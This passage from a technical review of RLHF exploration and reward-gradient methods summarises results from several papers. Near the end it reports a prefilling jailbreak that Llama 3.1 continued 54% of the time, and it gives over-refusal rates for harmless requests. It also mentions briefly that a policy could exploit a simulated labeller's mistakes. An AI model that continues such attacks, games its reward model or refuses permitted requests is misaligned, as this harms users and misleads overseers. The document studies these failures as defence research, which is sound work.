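| Off-topic | 4% | −2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

With passive exploration, about 90% of the pairs are two plain explanations and only 2% include a joke, so the labellers will take a long time to show whether jokes are an improvement.

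*Optimism* means treating each uncertain score as if it were as high as the evidence reasonably allows. This ranks the joke first, at 1.4. People's labels then either show that the policy has found a better response or lower the joke's score until the program stops selecting it for comparison.

*Thompson sampling* uses randomness to make a similar choice. The program randomly draws one plausible set of scores and picks the response with the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, it picks the joke in about 37% of draws, the plain explanation in nearly all the rest, and the off-topic response almost never.

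Another approach is to treat a comparison as most informative when the labeller's *choice* is most uncertain. The off-topic explanation has the most uncertain score, but people would almost certainly reject it, so a label for it would add little. Within one typical error either way, the chance that a person prefers the plain explanation to the joke ranges from 40% to 69%, while the chance that they prefer it to the off-topic explanation ranges only from 89% to 98%. The reward model would therefore learn more from comparing the plain explanation with the joke.

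Coste and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement for the opposite purpose, to lower the scores of uncertain responses. The two uses are compatible, because it makes sense to penalize uncertainty when nobody will check the response and to seek it out when a person is about to judge it.

### Choosing pairs for a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of choosing pairs of responses in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote candidate responses, and an exploration method selected two of them. They then trained a reward model on the resulting choices in batches of 32.

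- Passive exploration took two responses straight from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high predicted scores, using a single reward model with no estimate of its own error.
- *Infomax* used an ensemble of ten small networks and selected the pair for which the predicted choice varied most between them.
- *Double Thompson sampling* drew one network from the ensemble and took its favourite response, then drew again until it had a different one.

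The last three methods each chose from 100 candidates. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000 comparisons while using roughly a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it chooses responses regardless of their quality and so can use labels on deciding which of two bad responses is worse. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

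One prompt shows how the error estimates help. The simulated labellers preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Under both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling, the reward model ranked the two responses in the wrong order at some point during training. Under double Thompson sampling, the error estimates still showed that the order was uncertain, so the method kept collecting relevant feedback, which corrected the ranking. Under Boltzmann exploration, the ranking was still wrong after 40,000 comparisons.

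The language model never changed in these experiments. To measure progress, the researchers had Gemini Nano generate 100 responses to each test prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This setup isolates the quality of the reward model, but it leaves out the difficulties of training a policy while its reward model changes.

A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between the responses in place of people, with enough randomness that it would repeat its choice on the same pair only about 62% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that real people can find comparisons hard to answer when they are chosen only for their informativeness. Measures of information gain partly avoid this, because a question people can't answer clearly reveals less.

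### XPO: a bonus in the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues built exploration into the training of the policy. Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, and a labeller chooses between them. The new policy then minimises:

loss = DPO loss on all comparisons so far + α · Σ log π(ỹ)

Here ỹ stands for the reference model's responses, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term makes those responses less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely, and people can then judge them.

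The connection to optimism comes from the formula for the best policy, which rearranges to:

β · log Z = r(y) − β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)]

The left side is the highest value of the objective that any policy can achieve. In the example with β = 0.5, response A had a reward of 0, a reference probability of 0.8 and an ideal probability of 0.35, so the best value is 0.41. A policy that writes A only 20% of the time implies a best value of 0.69. Writing familiar responses less often therefore amounts to assuming that some other response is better. The DPO part of the loss corrects this assumption as labels arrive.

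XPO is guaranteed to get within ε of the best value using a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C measures how hard it would be to cover all the responses the possible policies might write. C can be small as long as some distribution covers those responses well, even if the reference model does not. Removing the need for the reference model to provide this coverage is the main advance over passive exploration.

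The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- No policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a fixed factor.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for very simple policies, so ordinary training may stop at a poor solution.

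The number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Widening the range by one point multiplies the number of comparisons by at least 55. When one response is far better than another, nearly every labeller picks the better one, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using a preference model instead of human labellers. After three rounds, the model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it scored 27.2, compared with 24.9 without the bonus. The researchers warn that changing the random seed can shift such results by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise.

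### Flaws in the bonuses and proposed repairs

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* identifies a flaw in the theory behind several bonuses of this type. In that theory, the reward model must fit the comparisons and also maximise the best achievable value, β · log Z, in the hope that it will give high scores to responses nobody has judged.

But adding the same number to every score is an easier way to satisfy both demands. Adding 100, for example, raises β · log Z by 100 without changing the predicted choices or the best policy. The paper proves that, with the usual KL penalty, this bonus does not change which policies result. With some other measures of distance from the reference model, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already writes often, which is the opposite of exploration.

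This criticism does not apply to XPO as implemented, because its bonus acts on the probabilities of particular responses. The paper's general bonus includes XPO's as a special case. Other versions replace the log-probability with different functions, all of which most heavily penalize responses that the reference model generates often.

The measured gains were mostly small. With a Mistral model, the new bonuses won 79.7% to 81.0% of comparisons on held-out prompts, as judged by another model, compared with 79.7% for XPO and 78.4% without a bonus. The wording of the responses became barely more varied.

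A test on mathematics problems gave clearer results. The researchers removed about 5,000 problems that the starting model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. Across three test sets, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the bonuses. The theory predicts this pattern, since a bonus should help most when the policy rarely writes a good response.

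Li and Yan found a different weakness, in the pairs that people compare. They constructed two examples with three responses each.

The first concerns VPO, a related method that compares two responses from the current policy and measures uncertainty relative to a fixed benchmark. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the benchmark has a reward of 1 while the other two have rewards of 0. If the first pair doesn't include the benchmark, the scores of the other two relative to it remain uncertain, so optimism makes the policy write those two. People then compare them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the benchmark. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

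XPO always compares responses against the reference model's, which makes it slow to learn which good response is better in the second example. Suppose the reference model almost always writes a terrible response with a reward of 0, and there are two good responses with rewards of 10 and 8. Labellers would choose the terrible response over the first about 0.005% of the time and over the second about 0.03% of the time, so detecting the difference would take thousands of comparisons. If they compared the two good responses directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time.

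Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, using the current policy as the benchmark. As the policy improves, the comparisons get closer and more informative. Li and Yan bound the method's *regret*, its total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, by a term that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). For small β this is close to the square root of T, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls as T grows.

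Their bound has no exponential dependence on the reward range. Xie and colleagues had called that dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but it now looks more like a consequence of how earlier methods chose pairs. However, the proof covers a single prompt with a short list of unrelated responses. The bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is useless for the 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens unless a later proof uses similarities between them.

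Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do use such similarities. Their method, DEPO, describes each response by 512 numbers taken from a language model's internal representation. For a pair of responses, let ψ be the difference between their two lists. DEPO keeps a matrix V that records which kinds of difference people have already judged, and it computes the uncertainty of a new pair as:

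b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The constant γ scales the uncertainty. Suppose γ = 1 and V starts with a value of 1 in every direction. After people have compared 99 pairs that differ only in length, each by one unit, another such pair has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1. A pair that differs only in humour, also by one unit, still has an uncertainty of 1.

DEPO adds an uncertainty term, b, to a response's implicit reward inside a sigmoid function, and training aims to raise the output. Since b doesn't depend on the policy being trained, it affects training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. An uncertainty of 1 raises the slope from 0.20 to 0.25 for a response with an implicit reward of −1, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20 for one with an implicit reward of 0. The term therefore mainly helps preserve uncertain responses that the policy has already become less likely to produce. This fits the researchers'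 aim of preventing training from ruling out responses too early, but it doesn't encourage exploration of uncertain responses in general.

After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO did modestly better than XPO and DPO in two evaluations. It scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. On prompts like those used in training, the preference model that had supplied the labels scored DEPO higher than the starting model 74.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for DPO.

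Zhang and colleagues also claim a tighter regret bound for diverse comparisons, but it can't improve on the old one under the paper's own assumptions. The exploration term in the new bound grows as √(d/γ′) instead of d, where d is the number of features and γ′ is the coverage of the least-covered direction. Because the paper assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1, γ′ can't exceed 1/d, so √(d/γ′) is always at least d.

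An experiment with DEPO supports Li and Yan's criticism of comparing against the reference model. DEPO's final average reward was 0.21 when it drew both responses from the current policy, and −2.63 when it paired a response from the previous policy with one from the reference model. Drawing both from the current policy may still make exploration fail in the worst case, as Xie and colleagues had warned.

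### What the starting model makes affordable

Reducing the number of labels still leaves the problem of finding responses worth labelling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts the rewards an algorithm requests and the responses it samples.

They measure coverage by the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) between the best policy and the reference model. If the best policy writes a response half the time and the reference model writes it one time in a million, the coverage coefficient is at least 500,000. A method such as XPO can in principle learn from few labels even then. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, *any* algorithm must sample about as many responses as the coefficient, unless it collects rewards for a large share of all possible responses. (The number never has to exceed e^(R/β),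 where R is the reward range, since the KL penalty prevents the best policy from moving further than that.)

In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and the algorithm must find it. It can sample from the reference model until that response appears. Or it can search for policy parameters that produce the response, but the number of parameter settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. No choice of comparisons avoids both the repeated sampling and the exponential search.

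The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It first draws many pairs from the reference model and requests rewards only for those that differ in a way earlier pairs did not. It finds these pairs with the same kind of matrix as DEPO. The number of rewards it needs depends on the number of features, so it can sample millions of pairs without more labels. It then fits a reward model and alternates between collecting new rewards and improving its estimates. To write a response, it draws candidates from the reference model and accepts them with a probability that rises with their estimated reward, ignoring the estimate where it has too little data.

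This makes generation expensive, since each response can require about as many candidates as the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues argue that some extra computation of this kind is unavoidable. They prove that label-efficient methods which only sample from policies of the trained form, as XPO does, can't always run in polynomial time. (Results about running time usually rest on unproved conjectures, so this one is less secure than the limit on sampling, which comes from counting.)

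Exploring token by token could reduce the computation needed. If the best policy is twice as likely as the reference model to choose each of 20 tokens, it is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole response. Foster and colleagues show that, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, the computation can depend on the ratio for each token instead of the ratio for the whole response. The algorithm has to be able to restart from the middle of a response, which is easy with text.

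All of these proofs treat the policy as a simple function of fixed features, roughly like a language model in which only the last layer can change. We don't know how well they describe the training of a whole network. In that setting too, a bonus can probably reduce the number of labels needed, but it probably can't efficiently produce a response that the starting model almost never writes.

### A tenfold saving in labels

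Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes the main researchers from the 2024 study, combined choosing comparisons with continually training the policy. Their policy was a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They tested four algorithms using 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt.

| Algorithm | Which responses the labeller compares | How training proceeds |
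|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Fits the reward model to all the labels, then trains the policy |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Retrains both from their starting points after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current policy | Adjusts both after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | As online, and also trains an ensemble |

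The information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 small networks, or *heads*, to the reward model. The heads all take the same internal representation of the text as input, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each of the 120 pairs that sixteen responses form, every head predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first response. The program selects the pair for which these predictions vary most.

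One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them could only reveal a preference about wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers.

This selection rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better here because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer labels go to ranking bad responses.

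The policy learns through a variant of the score-function estimator. For a pair of responses, the reward model predicts the probability p that a person would prefer the first. The update multiplies the slope of the first response's log-probability by:

p − ½ + ε

The program then repeats this with the order reversed. If p is 0.7, the two responses get signals of 0.2 and −0.2 before ε is added. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent parameters.

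Without the small positive number ε, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge*, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse final results than the nudge.

Adding the constant ε to the reward changes the average gradient here because the program selects many of the pairs, often taking the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. If all the responses were drawn freely from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average. With selected pairs, it makes the chosen responses somewhat more likely overall, which might offset the tendency of negative signals to push probability towards text that nobody has examined.

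The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report gains of two to five times for earlier work on active exploration, which used narrower sets of prompts. Their own tenfold gain comes only partly from choosing informative pairs, because their algorithm also uses fresh samples, continual updates and the nudge, all of which the offline algorithm lacks. The online and periodic versions both did much better than the offline one, and choosing the pairs improved the results further.

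They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with the online algorithm. Its labels were as fresh as the online algorithm's, which suggests that a reward model remains useful even when new judgments arrive continually. A reward model can score the 14 candidates the labeller never sees and responses to additional prompts.

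### The projected thousandfold saving

The most widely quotable figure in the paper is a forecast. Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm to do as well with one million labels as offline training would with one billion. They fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

w = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the algorithms, and a larger b means faster improvement. Because b differs, the ratio between the label counts needed for the same win rate keeps growing as the win rate rises. Each tenfold increase in labels for the new algorithm matches roughly a 150-fold increase for the offline one, based on the rounded figures of 20,000 against 200,000 and one million against one billion.

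The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has tested at that scale. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. Its formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. In the 2024 experiments, however, the win rates of all four methods appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If win rates levelled off in the same way at a million labels, the projected ratio would be meaningless.

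Both figures also depend on a simulated labeller, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same model made every choice during training and judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts. This is a fair test of how quickly an algorithm learns one fixed set of preferences, but a policy could also raise its win rate by exploiting the simulator's mistakes without writing better answers.

People may also judge the selected pairs less reliably than the simulator did. The Bradley–Terry formula set how random the simulator's choices were, and they didn't become more random when two answers were long or technical. In one of the paper's examples, the most informative pair consists of two long explanations of a 1933 order on gold ownership, which reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. A tired labeller might well choose between them at random.

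Finally, the algorithm selects from 16 responses that the policy has already written, so it can pick a somewhat unusual response for labelling but can't supply one that the policy almost never writes.

### One model as policy, reward and environment

In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had proposed doing without a separate reward model. The group included Benjamin Van Roy, a co-author of both Google DeepMind studies. They pointed out that a language model can fill every role in the decision process. It is the policy because it chooses tokens, it can simulate the transitions because each one only adds a token to the text, and its log-probabilities can serve as the reward function.

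Their method, ILHF, samples two responses, asks a person to choose, and trains the model so that its probabilities match the choice. If π(A) and π(B) are the probabilities of the two responses, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability:

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities as scores. Training the reward function and training the policy become the same step, as in DPO, but without a reference model.

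Xu and colleagues wanted a model whose responses reflect the whole population, whereas ordinary RLHF tends to concentrate on whatever response most people prefer. In a toy problem with two possible responses, two thirds of people preferred the first and one third preferred the second, which the starting model wrote 23% of the time. REINFORCE almost eliminated the second response. Adding a KL penalty could keep its probability near 23%, but only ILHF raised it to one third.

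Xu and colleagues also combined ILHF with an ensemble of language models, using one randomly chosen member for each prompt so that the responses would reflect the model's uncertainty. This was an early version of later exploration methods, though Xu and colleagues tested it only on simple artificial data.

A model that serves as both policy and reward model still needs an outside labeller. Its log-probabilities reflect what it currently tends to write, and only the labeller's choices can show where this differs from what people want. The 2026 results also count against combining the two roles when labels are scarce, although Asghari and colleagues measured how often a simulated labeller preferred the responses, not whether the responses represented a whole population.

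## 2024 to 2026: sending the reward model's gradient through the text

Choosing comparisons well improves the reward model, but the policy still learns from only one score per response. Suppose the reward model gives an explanation of why the sky is blue a score of 1.2. Policy gradients use only that score, although one backward pass through the reward model would also show how the score depends on the text. If the network represents each token by 4,000 numbers, the backward pass for a 100-token explanation gives 400,000 slopes, one for each number. These might show that the score would rise if the fourth word's numbers were closer to those for "scatters". Policy gradients can detect this only by sampling both versions and comparing their scores.

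Using these gradients is still a way of searching against the reward model, so it adds no new information about human preferences. But it could be much faster than sampling, and developers of image generators have used it since 2023.

### Image generators, where the gradient gets through

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns to remove noise from corrupted images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean image remains (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). With a common sampling method, only the starting noise is random, and every later step is a smooth calculation. The pathwise gradient therefore applies, as it does for a room temperature written as y = μ + z. Backpropagation can run from the reward model's score to the image,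 back through all the steps, and into the diffusion model's parameters.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) sent the reward model's gradient through Stable Diffusion, an open image model that took 50 steps to generate each image. Their reward model rated the beauty of images, and their prompts were the names of 45 animals. The ratings rose more than 200 times faster than with reinforcement learning.

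Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which for 50 steps would take about a terabyte of memory. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) halved the memory by training 800,000 added parameters instead of the original 800 million. They then recomputed most intermediate results instead of storing them, which cut the memory to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

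The length of the chain caused problems even though every step was differentiable. Clark and colleagues found that gradients could explode when backpropagated through all 50 steps, and that using only the last step gave the best results for the compute used. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full chain, the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and produced the same image for every prompt. But they also found that early steps mostly determine what is in the picture and late steps its fine detail, so a gradient that reaches only the last step has little influence on content. They therefore backpropagated through a random number of steps each time, between 0 and 50, which produced the best results in their human evaluations. The two groups judged success differently, so their recommendations don't necessarily conflict.

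### GRADE, step by step

A 100-token response is also a long chain, and each of its links contains a sampling gap. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, bridges the gaps with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The method works like this:

1. The policy computes its probabilities for the next token, and Gumbel-softmax turns them into a weighted mixture of tokens, or *soft token*.
2. The weights average the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents them, into a *soft embedding*.
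3. The policy reads the soft embedding as if it were a real token and computes the next soft token from it, until the response is complete.
4. The reward model applies the same weights to its own embeddings and scores the result.
5. Backpropagation runs from the score through the reward model and the soft tokens to the policy's parameters. A KL penalty also contributes to the gradient.

In the straight-through version, both networks read real tokens, and only the backward pass uses the slopes of the weights.

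Step 4 requires both networks to have the same vocabulary, since otherwise the weight for "light" could land on an unrelated token. It also requires a differentiable reward, which rules out a labeller's click or the result of running a program. Soft tokens use a lot of memory because each one has a weight for every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. To save memory, GRADE keeps only the 256 most probable tokens at each position.

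### A test on film reviews

In Nel's only test, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, writing up to 64 tokens after the first sentence or two. The policy was the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model. The reward model was a copy of Qwen3 with a small added classifier, trained to recognise positive reviews from 5,000 labelled examples. Each method made 250 updates with 16 responses per update.

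| Method | Reward on new prompts | Reported gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | About 2 hours |
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | About 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | About 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | Not given | About 1.5 hours |

Nel credits the result to quieter gradients and offers a proposition that, under mild conditions, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has a higher variance than REINFORCE. The first row of the table contradicts this. With plain soft tokens, the variance was almost 1,400 times that of REINFORCE, and the gradient's length sometimes exceeded 200. (The paper's text calls these same figures standard deviations, but the order is the same either way.)

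Pathwise gradients don't always have lower variance than score-function estimates. Suppose a controller draws a temperature y from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is sin(10y), which oscillates quickly. The slope of this reward ranges from −10 to 10, so the pathwise estimate has a variance of about 50. The score-function estimate uses only the reward's value, and its variance is about 0.5. Pathwise gradients tend to have lower variance when the reward changes gently over the range of outputs that the policy samples. The output of a deep network that reads dozens of soft tokens, each computed from the ones before, may not change so gently.

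The straight-through version had very low variance, but that doesn't show its gradients were correct, since an estimator that always returned zero would have no variance. Straight-through gradients are biased, as the example with the rewards b and b² showed, and Nel did not measure the bias. Nel planned to reduce it by lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature was still about 1.82. In the earlier example with responses A and B, that temperature gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43, so the mixtures were probably still far from real tokens.

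The reward of 0.763 is also less impressive than it looks, because the straight-through policy moved much further from its starting model than REINFORCE did. It ended at a KL divergence of 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. All the methods trained with a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence. If these are the values that entered the objective, the penalty subtracted between 1.0 and 1.2 points from the straight-through policy's score, more than its entire reward, and REINFORCE would have done much better on the training objective.

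The baselines were also weak. PPO did worse than plain REINFORCE, and Xu and colleagues had already found that small batches can ruin PPO's performance. Nel did not test RLOO or GRPO. Weak baselines had also made Gumbel-softmax look better in 2016. The classifier that supplied the reward also judged the results, and nobody checked whether the reviews still made sense. The experiment shows that a straight-through gradient can stay useful over 64 tokens of generation in a modern language model, which was not obvious beforehand. It doesn't show that the method works better than a well-tuned policy gradient, or that it works for a reward more complicated than positive sentiment.

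### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that ordinary policy gradients may already contain some of what GRADE tries to add. They start from a process like image denoising, in which every step is differentiable. Backpropagation carries a list of slopes backwards through the steps, and at each step these slopes measure how much the final reward would change if the current state changed slightly. Averaged over the remaining randomness, the list equals the *value gradient*, the slope of the expected future reward.

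They then use the fact that the score-function and pathwise estimators can have the same average. Both averaged 4 in the room-temperature example, where the policy added noise of a fixed shape to an adjustable mean. With such a policy, GRPO's update is on average the same as one that backpropagates the value gradient, even though GRPO has no value model.

With text, the sampling gap cuts the chain at every token. But a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, gives the gradient another route. Through attention, its calculation at each position uses its internal representations of earlier positions. So when the training program backpropagates from the probability of a later token, some of the gradient reaches the earlier positions without passing through the sampled tokens. This gradient leaves out how a change at one position would affect which token the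 policy draws there and, through that token, the rest of the text.

Asadulaev and colleagues bound the size of this missing part at each token by:

C · √(H / log V)

H is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and is zero if the policy is certain. V is the size of the vocabulary, and C depends on the network and on the temperature of the relaxation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the square root is 0.25 if the policy gives "light" 60% and "air" 40%, and 0.07 if it gives "light" 99%. Since a pretrained model is nearly certain of most tokens, the missing part should usually be small.

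The argument assumes that the reward and every transition are differentiable, that the policy adds fixed noise to a mean, and that the advantages are treated as constants. It also assumes that PPO-style clipping is inactive, which is true only near the start of each round of updates. Sampling a token from a vocabulary violates the first two assumptions, so for text the result compares real training with a hypothetical smooth version. The smooth version isn't necessarily the better guide, because its gradient is biased, whereas the score-function estimator is unbiased for real tokens.

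The bound is also tightest where the policy is certain of the next token, and there is hardly anything to learn at those positions. The choices that decide whether an answer is good are more likely to come at uncertain tokens, where the bound is loose.

The paper also makes a small mistake in its account of attention. It says that in older recurrent networks, unlike in transformers, the sampling gap blocks all credit from passing between steps. But its own formula for a recurrent network passes the internal state directly from one step to the next, so credit can bypass the gap in those networks too.

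If the hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning should help most when a model has both a usable gradient and room to improve. The room to improve is small if the model never samples a good answer or if nearly all its answers are already good. To test this, Asadulaev and colleagues ran GRPO from 20 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The prediction had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains.

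That result is encouraging but limited. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave the correct label. With a one-label answer, no later tokens can pass credit back to earlier ones, so the task doesn't test the hypothesis's main claim. The correlation could also come largely from how much room there was for improvement, which matters under any account of policy gradients.

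### Language models that fill in blanks

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. It predicts probabilities for every blank at once, fills in a few tokens, and repeats until no blanks are left. Lamba and colleagues point out that such a model often can't calculate the exact probability of a finished response and has to estimate it. Policy gradients depend on that probability, so the estimate makes them noisier or less accurate, which makes using the reward model's gradient more attractive.

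*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient while the language model fills in the blanks. Before each batch of tokens becomes final, the program adjusts the predicted probabilities in the direction that raises the reward. The reward model needs a complete text to score, so the program has to use stand-ins for the remaining blanks.

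Earlier methods used either soft embeddings or sampled tokens with a straight-through gradient. A soft embedding can lie far from every real word, in a region where the reward model had no training. A sampled token is a proper input, but its slope may be wrong for the mixture that the program is adjusting. The new method, EntRGi, blends the two at each position:

input = (1 − w) · soft embedding + w · sampled token's embedding

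The weight w is the entropy at that position divided by its maximum, which is about 11 for this model. If the model splits a blank 60–40 between two words, w is 0.06 and the input is almost entirely soft. If the entropy is 5, w is 0.45. The input is therefore softest where the model is confident, and there the mixture is close to a single real word.

The table shows results for Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts from two benchmarks. Each method generated four responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. A separate language model then judged that response.

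| Method | RewardBench 2: reward | RewardBench 2: outside judge | RM-Bench: reward | RM-Bench: outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 2.99 | 4.15 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Soft embeddings | 3.95 | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| Sampled tokens, straight-through | 3.62 | 4.22 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 | 4.25 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

Soft embeddings beat the straight-through method on reward here, but did much worse with GRADE. One likely reason is that GRADE passes each soft token back into the policy to produce the next, so errors build up from token to token, whereas a diffusion model predicts all the blanks at once. But at a lower sampling temperature, the straight-through method had the higher reward on both benchmarks, so it isn't settled which method is better even for diffusion models.

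Tejaswi and colleagues also trained models to imitate their own gradient-guided responses. In the same number of training steps, this raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than a version of GRPO for diffusion models did, a relative gain of 70%. But each step took longer, and the new method was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. The method also worked with a reward model whose vocabulary only partly matched the policy's, though the gains were smaller. In that case, it ignored the tokens that didn't match.

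### Using the slope while writing

A developer can also use reward gradients to steer an ordinary left-to-right model without changing its parameters. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics problems. The language model drafts a complete answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers that determine each token's probabilities, to raise the reward while keeping the text probable under the language model. The program samples only the next token from the adjusted probabilities. If this token differs from the one in the draft, the model rewrites the rest of the answer after it, and the program keeps the new token only if the new answer scores higher. Then it moves on to the following token.

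The best policy under a KL penalty gives a response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The logarithm of this is log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so its gradient combines the same two terms as the gradient of ∇-Reasoner's objective. Wang and colleagues prove that following this gradient with the right amount of added noise would draw samples from the best policy. Their proof treats text as continuous, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee that the method samples from that policy.

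These are the percentages of problems solved by Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, after instruction tuning:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Most common answer of eight | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Highest-scoring answer of eight | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |

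The gains over the simpler methods are small, and on AIME 2025 a plain majority vote, which needs no reward model, did better. Wang and colleagues also report up to 40% fewer model calls. But they count a pass over a whole sequence as one call, the same as generating a single token, so this isn't a saving in time.

A better sign that the slope is useful comes from the rate at which the program rejected new candidates. With eight answers sampled at random, about 66% of candidates should fail to beat the best one so far, and that is what happened without gradients. With gradients, the program rejected only 29% to 40%. (Some of the difference may arise because the gradient-guided candidates share an opening that the program has already selected.)

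*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes GGRO, a method that intervenes less often. GGRO lets the model write normally until the entropy of the next token passes a threshold. It then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the score most, inserts that token, and lets the model continue. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which looks like a misprint, because the candidates' scores did go up.) GGRO tries this several times at each such point and keeps the highest-scoring segment. At the recommended threshold, inserted tokens make up about 10% of the text.

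This matters for exploration because the inserted token can be one that the model would almost never write. Lin and Zhang tested it with an attack that supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, which the model then tends to continue. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied 54.0% of the time. Taking the best of 64 samples reduced this to 34.3%, and GGRO reduced it to 26.2%. When they removed the gradient and sampled the candidate segments from the model instead, the rate rose to 38.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, removing the gradient lowered accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.9%. So the gradient helped most where good continuations were rare, which is where ordinary sampling struggles. However, GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for the best of 64.

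How well GGRO works depends on the quality of the reward model that supplies the gradient. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, its rate of harmful answers was 59.4%, barely below the 60.5% of the best competing method.

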